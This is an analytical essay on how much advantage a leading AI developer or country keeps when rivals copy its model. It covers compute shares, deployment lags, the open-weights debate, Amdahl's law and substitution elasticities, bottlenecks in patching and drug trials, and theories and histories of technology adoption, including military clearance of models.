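A rival that copies the leader's model file gets a model of the same quality, but it needs as much computing power as the leader to run as many copies. Stewart reports that about 72% of the computing power in AI chips has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

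Suppose that the best American model needs one attempt at a job where the best Chinese model needs three, that an attempt takes the same compute on both, and that each country runs its own model on all its chips. The American chips finish

7.2 × 3 = 21.6

jobs for every job that the Chinese chips finish. If China obtains a perfect copy of the American model, it triples its output at once and the ratio falls to 7.2. Copying the model has removed the factor of three that came from quality, and the factor of 7.2 that comes from chips remains.

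Copying does much more damage when the leader has fewer chips than its rival. In the earlier example, a leader with 100 units of compute and a model that solved 90% of problems produced 90 units of output, while a rival with 1,000 units and a weaker model produced 600. If the rival copies the leader's model, it produces 900. A leak would therefore hurt a small developer competing with a large cloud company more than it would hurt a country with most of the world's chips.

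A country's share of AI compute is a rough guide to what its developers can run. Chinese developers can rent chips in other countries, and American companies compete with one another as well as with China. The numbers for China are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It also estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the compute in China.

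China won't easily make up the difference with its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

A rival with fewer chips can make up some of the shortfall in copies by running a cheaper model. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 45 times less. If half of Anthropic's price was profit and DeepSeek sold at cost, DeepSeek's model would be about 22 times cheaper to run, which is more than enough to offset having 7.2 times fewer chips on those tasks. But DeepSeek has published the model, so American companies can run it too, and their larger number of chips would let them run proportionally more copies of it.

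Some jobs need so few instances that a good enough model can do them and the number of chips hardly matters. In an Epoch AI experiment that Stewart also reports, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### How much of a lead is left to use

The leader's advantage is shorter than its head start, because organizations need time to test a new model and change how they work before they get much from it. Suppose the leader gets a model six months before its rival but needs four months to put it to use. If the rival can use its copy on the day it arrives, the leader has an advantage for only two months.

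The rival usually needs some time as well, which extends the advantage:

advantage = lead + rival's deployment time − leader's deployment time

| Lead | Leader's deployment time | Rival's deployment time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | none | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | none | none |

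Epoch AI measured a four-month lead for closed models over open ones. At that lead, a leader that took four months to deploy would have no advantage over a rival that was ready in advance. A rival can prepare by watching how the leader uses the model and building its own systems around an older one, so that it only has to replace the model file.

A leader that keeps releasing better models can repeat the advantage. If it has a new model every six months and the first row of the table applies each time, both sides use the same model for four months and the leader is ahead for the next two. If both sides need four months, the leader starts using each new model just as the rival starts using the previous one, and so stays a generation ahead.

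### Whether to publish the weights

The main argument for keeping weights closed is that nobody can take them back once they are published. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently, and that anyone who has the weights can often reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Keeping the most capable models closed gives defenders some months to fix their systems before attackers can use similar models without restrictions. It also protects the revenue that pays for training. Martens describes free-riding as a dilemma for governments because it increases competition now but may reduce investment in the next model.

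In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organizations made the opposite case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open models let hospitals, universities and small firms build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, keep their own data, and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that competition among many developers spreads the gains more widely. On security, they say that closed models can fail or leak without outsiders noticing, that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They accept that a developer can't control a published model and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask governments to address unlawful extraction through targeted rules and leave ordinary distillation alone.

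Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal group can. Pilz and colleagues expect the answer to differ by field. For example, a strong model that predicts how proteins behave might not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

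The benefit of withholding a model also depends on what other developers publish. If an equally good open model appears four months later, the first developer has gained four months, which may be enough to repair known software faults but not to rebuild a hospital's computer systems. OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter, and neither releases the weights of its best models.

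## Inputs that cannot be copied along with the model

A developer with the best model, plenty of chips and no rival holding a copy can still lack other things the work requires. A Tiger tank needed a trained driver, and a thousand drug designs need a laboratory. The copying argument's fifth premise is that a model's output becomes economic or military strength without waiting for a scarce input.

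Suppose a job takes people ten hours and AI can take over eight of them. If the AI is ten times as fast as the people, the job takes 2.8 hours. If it is a hundred times as fast, the job takes 2.08 hours, and no AI can bring it below two. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

This is Amdahl's law again, except that s now stands for the part of the work that AI speeds up. In the research team example, it stood for the part that held the team back.

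| Share that AI speeds up | AI 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Running more copies of a model can speed up the work it already does, but widening the share of work it can do usually takes a model with new abilities. If a model speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, making that part another ten times faster raises output by about a third, while widening the share to 95% at the original tenfold speedup nearly doubles it.

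A lead in the number of instances therefore counts for less as AI becomes plentiful. Suppose the leader has three times as many instances as its rival, and 80% of a job speeds up in proportion to their number. If the rival's instances make that part 10 times as fast and the leader's make it 30 times as fast, the whole job becomes 3.6 times as fast for the rival and 4.4 times as fast for the leader, so the leader produces only 24% more. If the rival's instances did not speed that part up at all and the leader's made it three times as fast, the leader would produce 2.1 times as much as the rival.

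### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law assumes that a job always has the same parts in the same proportions. A company can sometimes change those parts, for example by having doctors see patients by video instead of in a clinic. But extra design work cannot replace the steel in a tank. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

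The standard formula keeps σ the same at every ratio, so economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Let R be the amount of work of the kind AI can do and N the amount of every other kind. With equal weights, output is

Y = (½R<sup>ρ</sup> + ½N<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

(At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of R × N.) Suppose we start with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1, and then increase R while N stays the same.

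| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times as much R | With 100 times as much | With no limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 4 | 4.9 | 41 | No ceiling |

The row for 0.5 repeats the first row of the Amdahl table. The economist Benjamin Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean, an average in which the smallest values count most.

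If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed input caps output, and the cheap input's share of income shrinks as it becomes more abundant. That share grows if the elasticity is above 1. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, illustrates the two outcomes with farming and textiles. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies but now accounts for 1% to 2% of American GDP after mechanization. British textile production grew in importance after power looms made cloth cheap.

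### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the elasticity between the economy's tasks at only 0.3. Every task is then a weak link, in the sense that infinite amounts of all the others still leave total output finite. If AI did some set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for. Software accounts for about 2%, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity at all the mental work that people do, which they put at a third of GDP. They calculate a gain of 18%.

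The history of computers is evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti also cite an analysis of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3. Both kinds of evidence come from machines that did narrow tasks, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can take over a whole job.

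History also suggests that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than their speed at any one of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if they had automated nothing new after 1950, even with their existing machines improving at the actual rate. The figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks companies had automated and when.

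Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to research, with an elasticity of 0.5 and machines accounting for a third of spending. If AI made every existing machine task infinitely productive, research would become 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of human researchers' work, research would be at most four times as fast, and if it took over 90%, at most 225 times as fast. Jones notes that even 2.25 is too high for fields that depend on equipment. If half the machine tasks belong to microscopes, centrifuges and other equipment that AI doesn't improve, the limit in the first case drops to 1.44.

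He takes his elasticity from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the median elasticity was about 0.5. That study measured how team members complement each other, which isn't quite the same as how people and AI complement each other.

### Models in which bottlenecks matter less

Barnett starts from a similar share of the economy but estimates a much larger gain. He had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. If AI increased the supply of remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000, he estimates that American GDP would about double with an elasticity of 0.5, which he considers pessimistic, and grow more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10.

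Barnett thinks the higher figure is more realistic, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers began working from home in 2020, but GDP fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall could have come from people who stopped working altogether. He also cites estimates that the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour is between 1 and 4.

The pandemic is weak evidence here. It showed that many office workers could do the same job at home, but not whether more office work could replace a plumber. Barnett acknowledges that the evidence could also mean that the elasticity is ordinary and people can do more than 34% of work remotely. He argues that automating remote work would have a very large effect even then. The comparison with skilled labour is also weak evidence, since some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, work with their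 hands.

Barnett also assumes that half the people AI displaces move to other kinds of work, which relieves the bottleneck there. The table applies Jones and Tonetti's formula to a third of the economy and adds this movement, with the simplifying assumption that only workers do the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity | Nobody moves | Half the displaced workers move | All of them move |
|---|---|---|---|
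| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The top left figure corresponds to the 18% that Jones and Tonetti report, though their formula gives 19%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the middle column gives nearly the doubling that Barnett found. His pessimistic case and the weak-link model are therefore closer to each other than their headline results suggest.

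Epoch AI's *GATE* model is harder to reconcile with weak links. Its default elasticity is about 0.6, also well below 1, yet it predicts that the world economy could grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). If workers can change jobs freely, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks multiplies the economy's effective labour by about 2.5 in *GATE*'s equations, and the model produces such gains within a few years.

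Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic. They stopped workers from changing jobs, made investors unsure how far automation could go, and assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

They don't take the precise numbers literally. By default, the model projects that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and its recommended AI investment for 2025 alone is $25 trillion.

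GATE and the weak-link model differ mainly in how soon AI reaches the remaining tasks. Epoch AI assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computing power and better methods. GATE ranks tasks by the computing they require and doesn't treat physical work separately, so heavy investment in chips removes one bottleneck after another. Jones and Tonetti tie the pace to how quickly machines improved in the past. If all machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3.

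Bayesian Investor (2026) makes the same objection to Jones and Tonetti in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*. The post expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation sooner than they do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

The long-run dispute matters less for the copying argument than for growth forecasts. A developer with a four-month lead has to work with the laboratories, factories and staff that exist during those months. In that time, AI will take over few of the remaining tasks, and companies will have little chance to rearrange their work around the rest. The low elasticities are therefore the safer guide over such a short period.

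### When the bottleneck moves

AI has sped up the search for software security flaws, but people still have to repair them. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, it had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that over 90% were real. The Next Web reported that developers had repaired only 97 flaws.

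Repairs remained slow. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 repaired flaws across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported a newer VulnCheck count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been repaired.

Some of the gap is ordinary delay, and some of the reports may not need a fix. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received five reports from the model, and one turned out to be a security flaw. Someone has to sort such reports before anyone can write a fix, and many open-source projects have only a few maintainers.

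Companies with larger staffs have done better. Anthropic says that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The shortage therefore comes partly from how companies are organized, which they can change, but more slowly than they can copy a model.

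Charles Jones points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because damaging one link can disable the whole chain. An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a flaw to be repaired, so a lead in finding flaws could be worth more to a country that wants to break into computers than to one that wants to protect them.

AI developers face bottlenecks in their own work too. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Decrypt, which reported the figures, added that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. (In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.)

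However, the 88% is a share of changes, and Amdahl's law requires a share of time, so the overall speedup can't be calculated from that figure alone. Suppose all changes used to take equally long and the other 12% now take no time. If people spend as long as before on the 88%, the whole job becomes about 14% faster. If they spend a tenth as long, it becomes about 11 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

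If a project were split equally between those two kinds of work, and a success saved all of a person's time while a failure saved none, people would still do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the coding. The project would need 48% of the original hours. Writing the serving code would take up 78% of the remaining hours, up from half. A thousand more agents as good at monitoring as the present ones would not help much with the coding.

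Drug development has a slower bottleneck, which is testing in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Extra instances can produce more candidate drugs in that time, but they can't make patients respond to a drug sooner.

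A better model could still help, because most drugs that enter human trials fail. A company that can afford only ten trials gains nothing from an eleventh candidate of the same quality, but it gains a great deal if its model picks ten that are twice as likely to work. A scarce input removes the leader's advantage in numbers but leaves much of its advantage in quality. An army that could train only a hundred tank crews would have had a similar reason to prefer a better tank, such as the Tiger.

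### From mathematics to manufacturing

The fifth premise holds best where the finished product is a file. Benjamin Jones expects highly capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. He expects a more modest effect on drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work. Extending this comparison to other activities gives a rough order.

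| Activity | What the model can deliver as a file | What else the result needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A complete proof | A proof checker, and people who want to understand the result |
| Cyber defence | Reports of flaws and code to repair them | Maintainers to approve the repairs and users to install them |
| Office work | Documents, analyses and messages | Decisions, meetings and people who can take responsibility |
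| Medicine | Diagnoses and designs for drugs | Patients, trials, nurses and surgeons |
| Manufacturing | Designs, schedules and programs for machines | Materials, energy, factories and robots |

OpenAI's agents and the model that formalized their proof took about 105 hours to get from the Navier–Stokes problem to a result that a computer could check. Rentosertib will take about 300 times as long to get from its first Phase 3 patient to approval, even if the trial succeeds.

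Jobs within a field can differ as much as the fields do. Reading a scan belongs near the top of the table and setting a broken leg near the bottom, though both are medicine. Office work is also not entirely digital. In Barnett's classification, people could do all five of the most important tasks remotely in only 13% of American occupations. An AI model could take over many of the tasks in the other 87%, but each occupation would still need someone to be there in person.

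## How organizations and countries take up a better model

A developer can load a better model onto its chips in under a minute, but the people who will use it need longer to change how they work. A hospital has the model once it downloads the weights, but its doctors have access only after someone has approved the model for use with patients' records and shown them how it works. Patients gain little until the hospital also rearranges jobs, for example by letting the model draft discharge letters and using the time saved for more appointments.

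Armed forces have owned new technology without getting much from it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier, but because it was committed to battleships, it valued carriers almost entirely for the planes that spotted targets for the battleships, as Horowitz (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields that could strike on their own.

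### What a firm has to know already

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Related knowledge also helps individuals learn. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

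A firm's research produces new knowledge and also helps the firm understand what others have discovered. This is one reason a developer that copies a leader's methods still benefits from running its own experiments.

Hiring experts or consultants only partly supplies the knowledge a firm lacks, because they still have to learn how the firm runs, who knows what and which problems matter, and most of that isn't written down. A single well-informed specialist isn't enough either, because colleagues need some background to understand what the specialist tells them.

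In the worst case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. It can't judge which new developments are important, so it sees no reason to invest, and the longer it waits the more it has to learn.

AI may weaken this effect, since beginners can ask a model to explain how to use it, which they can't do with a new chemical process. But a model doesn't come with knowledge of a particular firm's routines, and the workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed said that firms' documents leave out much of this knowledge.

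### Money and reorganization

In 2010, the political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a similar theory for armed forces, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and how much organizational change it requires. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* identifies cost per unit as the main part of the financial requirement, and notes that an innovation with civilian uses counts as cheaper to adopt. The organizational change is easier for forces that are young, spend a lot on research and define their main task broadly.

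Three cases in Horowitz's book, as described in the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review *The Diffusion of Military Power*, show how the requirements combine.

| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganization needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling | Low | A few states built them, and falling costs let in more |
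| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF think its size would be a better measure. The disagreement matters for AI because the theory can predict who will adopt a new model only if someone can measure flexibility beforehand. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about military culture have a related problem, because it can be hard to tell whether an organization can adopt something until it has tried.

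In 2018, Horowitz expected the hardware for training to be a barrier, but he expected a finished algorithm to spread easily because it is software, and commercial demand to speed this up. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. At Roodman's rate, a thirteenfold drop each year, a use that costs $1.3 million this year would cost about $100,000 next year. The cost of retraining a staff or closing a department doesn't fall nearly as fast, so reorganization becomes the main obstacle.

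According to Horowitz, the leading military power has traditionally run the greatest risk of failing to reorganize, and it may believe it is ahead until that failure matters. He also suggests that if no country can keep a lead in AI for long, advanced militaries will have systems of similar quality and will compete on quantity again. In that case, copying would favour whoever has the most chips and equipment, even if somebody else trained the model.

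### One industry or the whole economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power shifts when one country adopts a general-purpose technology more quickly than any other, according to a summary in Asia Policy (2025). A general-purpose technology is one with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity. Many historians instead explain a great power's rise by its lead in inventing for one or two new industries, such as textiles or chemicals.

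Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this partly to American firms in many industries adopting machine tools and standardized parts. On this view, a country most needs a large supply of competent engineers who can adapt a technology to ordinary uses, and a few brilliant laboratories matter less.

The three theories predict different outcomes when one country has the best model and a rival is slightly behind but spreads its model faster.

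| Theory | Country with the best model | Rival that spreads its model faster |
|---|---|---|
| Absorptive capacity | Gains only where its firms already have related skills | Can get more from a worse model, and is better prepared for the next one |
| Adoption capacity | Keeps its advantage while the model is costly to copy or others can't reorganize | Gains military power if it reorganizes first |
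| Ding's diffusion theory | Earns large profits in the AI industry | Grows faster over decades and may become the stronger power |

The reviewer in Asia Policy calls Ding's answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying". One difficulty is that the book's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and the winners had other advantages too. The United States, for example, had a huge domestic market as well as plenty of engineers.

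People who accept the theory also disagree about what it implies today. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin thinks China is doing better, because its companies are putting "good enough" AI into wide use while American companies pursue the most capable model.

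### From steam to electric motors

The economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* made factory electrification the standard example of slow adoption. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that Edison began selling electric power in 1882 and that a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. The percentages below come from David's article, as reported in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and from *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

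| Year | Electricity's share of power for driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Probable first use |
| 1900 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Devine also describes what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

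The first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. In 1895, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually each machine got its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

With unit drive, a factory no longer needed shafts, so it could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved faster, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the others. These changes were worth more than the saving in energy.

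Productivity rose only when factories made these changes. In Devine's figures, output per hour of labour in manufacturing rose 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital rose 52% in the same decade, after halving over the previous 40 years.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrifying. Their old buildings still worked, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright also warn against attributing all the gains to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and real industrial wages in the 1920s were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to use labour more efficiently.

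Countries that started electrifying their factories later did it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 its industry was more electrified than that of the United States. Small electric motors let Japan's little weaving sheds and match factories mechanize without buying a steam engine.

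This supports the view that a follower can spread a technology faster than the country that led, but it also shows that the resulting productivity gains can be modest. Productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew about 2.9% a year from 1908 to 1938, compared with 2.5% a year in the United States over nearly the same period. At those rates, Japan's productivity would rise about 12% relative to that of the United States in 30 years. In Britain, manufacturing productivity grew only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, despite rapid electrification.

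### A dip before the gain

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern after the shape that measured productivity traces on a graph. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends money and time on retraining people, cleaning up data and redesigning its work. National statistics count the cost of this work but mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first and rises later, when the firm uses what it has built.

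Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a month. For a year, 20 of them redesign the work around AI, and output drops to 80 units a month. After that, the firm produces 130 a month. It loses 240 units during the redesign and needs another eight months to make them up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software were counted. There is some evidence of a dip with AI too. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers lost productivity at first after adopting AI, and that older firms lost more, as Horowitz's theory would suggest. The study covers industrial AI from before language models spread, and language models are much easier to install.

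A dip in output is a problem for a leader with a short head start. If the firm in the example gets a model four months before its rival, it is still producing 80 units a month when the rival gets a copy. If the rival learns enough from the leader's early mistakes to complete its redesign in six months, it finishes in month ten, two months before the leader.

People can also use the J-curve to excuse a technology that will never pay off. In its early years, such a technology looks the same as one that will, so low productivity today is not evidence of high productivity later.

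### What firms do with the models they have

Access to AI had become common by 2026. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) reports that about one in six internet users worldwide uses ChatGPT every week, and that more than two million businesses use it, twice as many as a year before. Businesses had been slower than individuals to start using AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025.

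Firms with the same access to AI use it very differently. OpenAI compared the top tenth of its business customers by AI use with the middle tenth.

| | Heaviest users | Middle group |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per active user, January 2026 | 2.6 times the middle group | 1 |
| Output tokens per active user, June 2026 | 8.3 times the middle group | 1 |
| Weekly users who use plugins, which connect the model to other tools | 21% | 9% |
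| Weekly users who use skills, which are reusable instructions for a task | 19% | 3% |

Selecting firms by how much they use AI guarantees some gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap tripled in five months. OpenAI attributes it to tools, training and redesigned work, much as Cohen and Levinthal would. But OpenAI sells tokens, so it has an interest in presenting heavy use as a success. Token use is also a better measure of what a firm spends than of what it gains, since a badly organized team of agents can use many tokens.

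Even in the jobs that suit AI best, workers use it for far fewer tasks than it could handle. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* reports an OpenAI study of more than 900 occupations. In the group most open to automation, which includes bookkeeping and data entry, AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks. Workers were using it for less than a quarter of those tasks, or at most about 22% of all their tasks.

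In an experiment with 6,000 office workers, generative AI reduced the time they spent on email by about three hours a week but did not significantly reduce the time they spent in meetings, according to OpenAI. Employees can decide on their own to answer emails faster, but they need other people's agreement to shorten or drop a meeting. Three hours is 7.5% of a 40-hour week, and the firm benefits only if employees do something useful with that time.

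Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in late 2025, against 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th. The United States had the best models but was well behind several countries that had trained none of the leading ones. These figures count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day, so the ranking may not show which countries use AI most.

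Revenue is a better measure of intensive use, and Stewart reports that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Graylin says that recent Chinese models sell at about a tenth of the price of American ones. If that held for all their sales, the Chinese developers would be selling roughly as many tokens as the two American companies. The comparison is also a poor guide to adoption within China, because many of the developers' customers are abroad. MiniMax gets about 70% of its revenue from international sales.

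### Clearing a model for military use

Armed forces have to do more than companies before they can use a new model. They must buy it through official channels, test it, approve it for secret data and often install it on separate computers. Graylin says the US military can take over 12 months to approve a system for secret information, a level of clearance known as Impact Level 6. He also cites unnamed reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for operations against Iran when the model was 20 months old. If that is true, their model was about 16 months behind the best one anyone could have downloaded, given the four-month lag of open-weight models.

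The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, now wants commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. In a Modern War Institute commentary on the order, Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute argues that the speed of adoption will decide who has the advantage in military AI. Simple arithmetic supports that view. If American models are four months ahead of Chinese ones and a Chinese agency needs six months to clear a new model, the clearance delay sets the agency back more than the gap between the models does.

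| Time the US military takes to clear a model | Who uses a model of that quality first |
|---|---|
| 12 months | China, by 2 months |
| 6 months | United States, by 4 months |
| 1 month | United States, by 9 months |

Cutting the delay from 12 months to one saves 11 months, almost three times the four-month lead. The six-month delay for China is only an assumption. Graylin says Chinese agencies have far fewer testing delays but gives no source. Dotterrer makes a similar case by pointing to Chinese institutions designed to move civilian technology into military use quickly, but these institutions could still be slow in practice.

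A model that passes the tests still has to run where soldiers need it. Staff at a headquarters can use a commercial data centre, but ships and forward bases may lose their connection and have only small computers on site, so each new model has to be adapted to that hardware.

The people who can do this work are scarce, and the US Army has trouble keeping them. It trains some officers in both machine learning and military operations, and in December 2025 created a separate career track for them. But the training and the assignment that follows take four years, and by then officers have often missed the posts they need for promotion. Participants have done worse in promotions than the rest of the force, according to an earlier article that Dotterrer cites. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Defense Department had not defined its AI workforce, so it could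 not fully assess what staff it had or needed.

How much an army has to reorganize depends on what it uses AI for. Horowitz contrasts Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, with a system that would help coordinate a whole battle. Maven sped up work that analysts already did, without threatening anyone important. Battle coordination would require new specialists and new promotion rules, and it could lower the standing of current leaders. By the same reasoning, an army should find it easier to use AI to summarize reports or order spare parts than to plan a campaign, where commanders have to trust its judgement.

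Some of the delay is useful. An enemy will try to deceive or hack a military model, and every copy will have the same weaknesses. A 30-day limit leaves less time to find them. A mistake in choosing a target also does much more harm than a mistake in drafting a memo, so a single deadline for both makes little sense.

### Slow institutions and fast agents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing better models, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and institutions can change, that better models don't speed this up much, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening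 reaction to infection. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after the doctor had spotted the problem.

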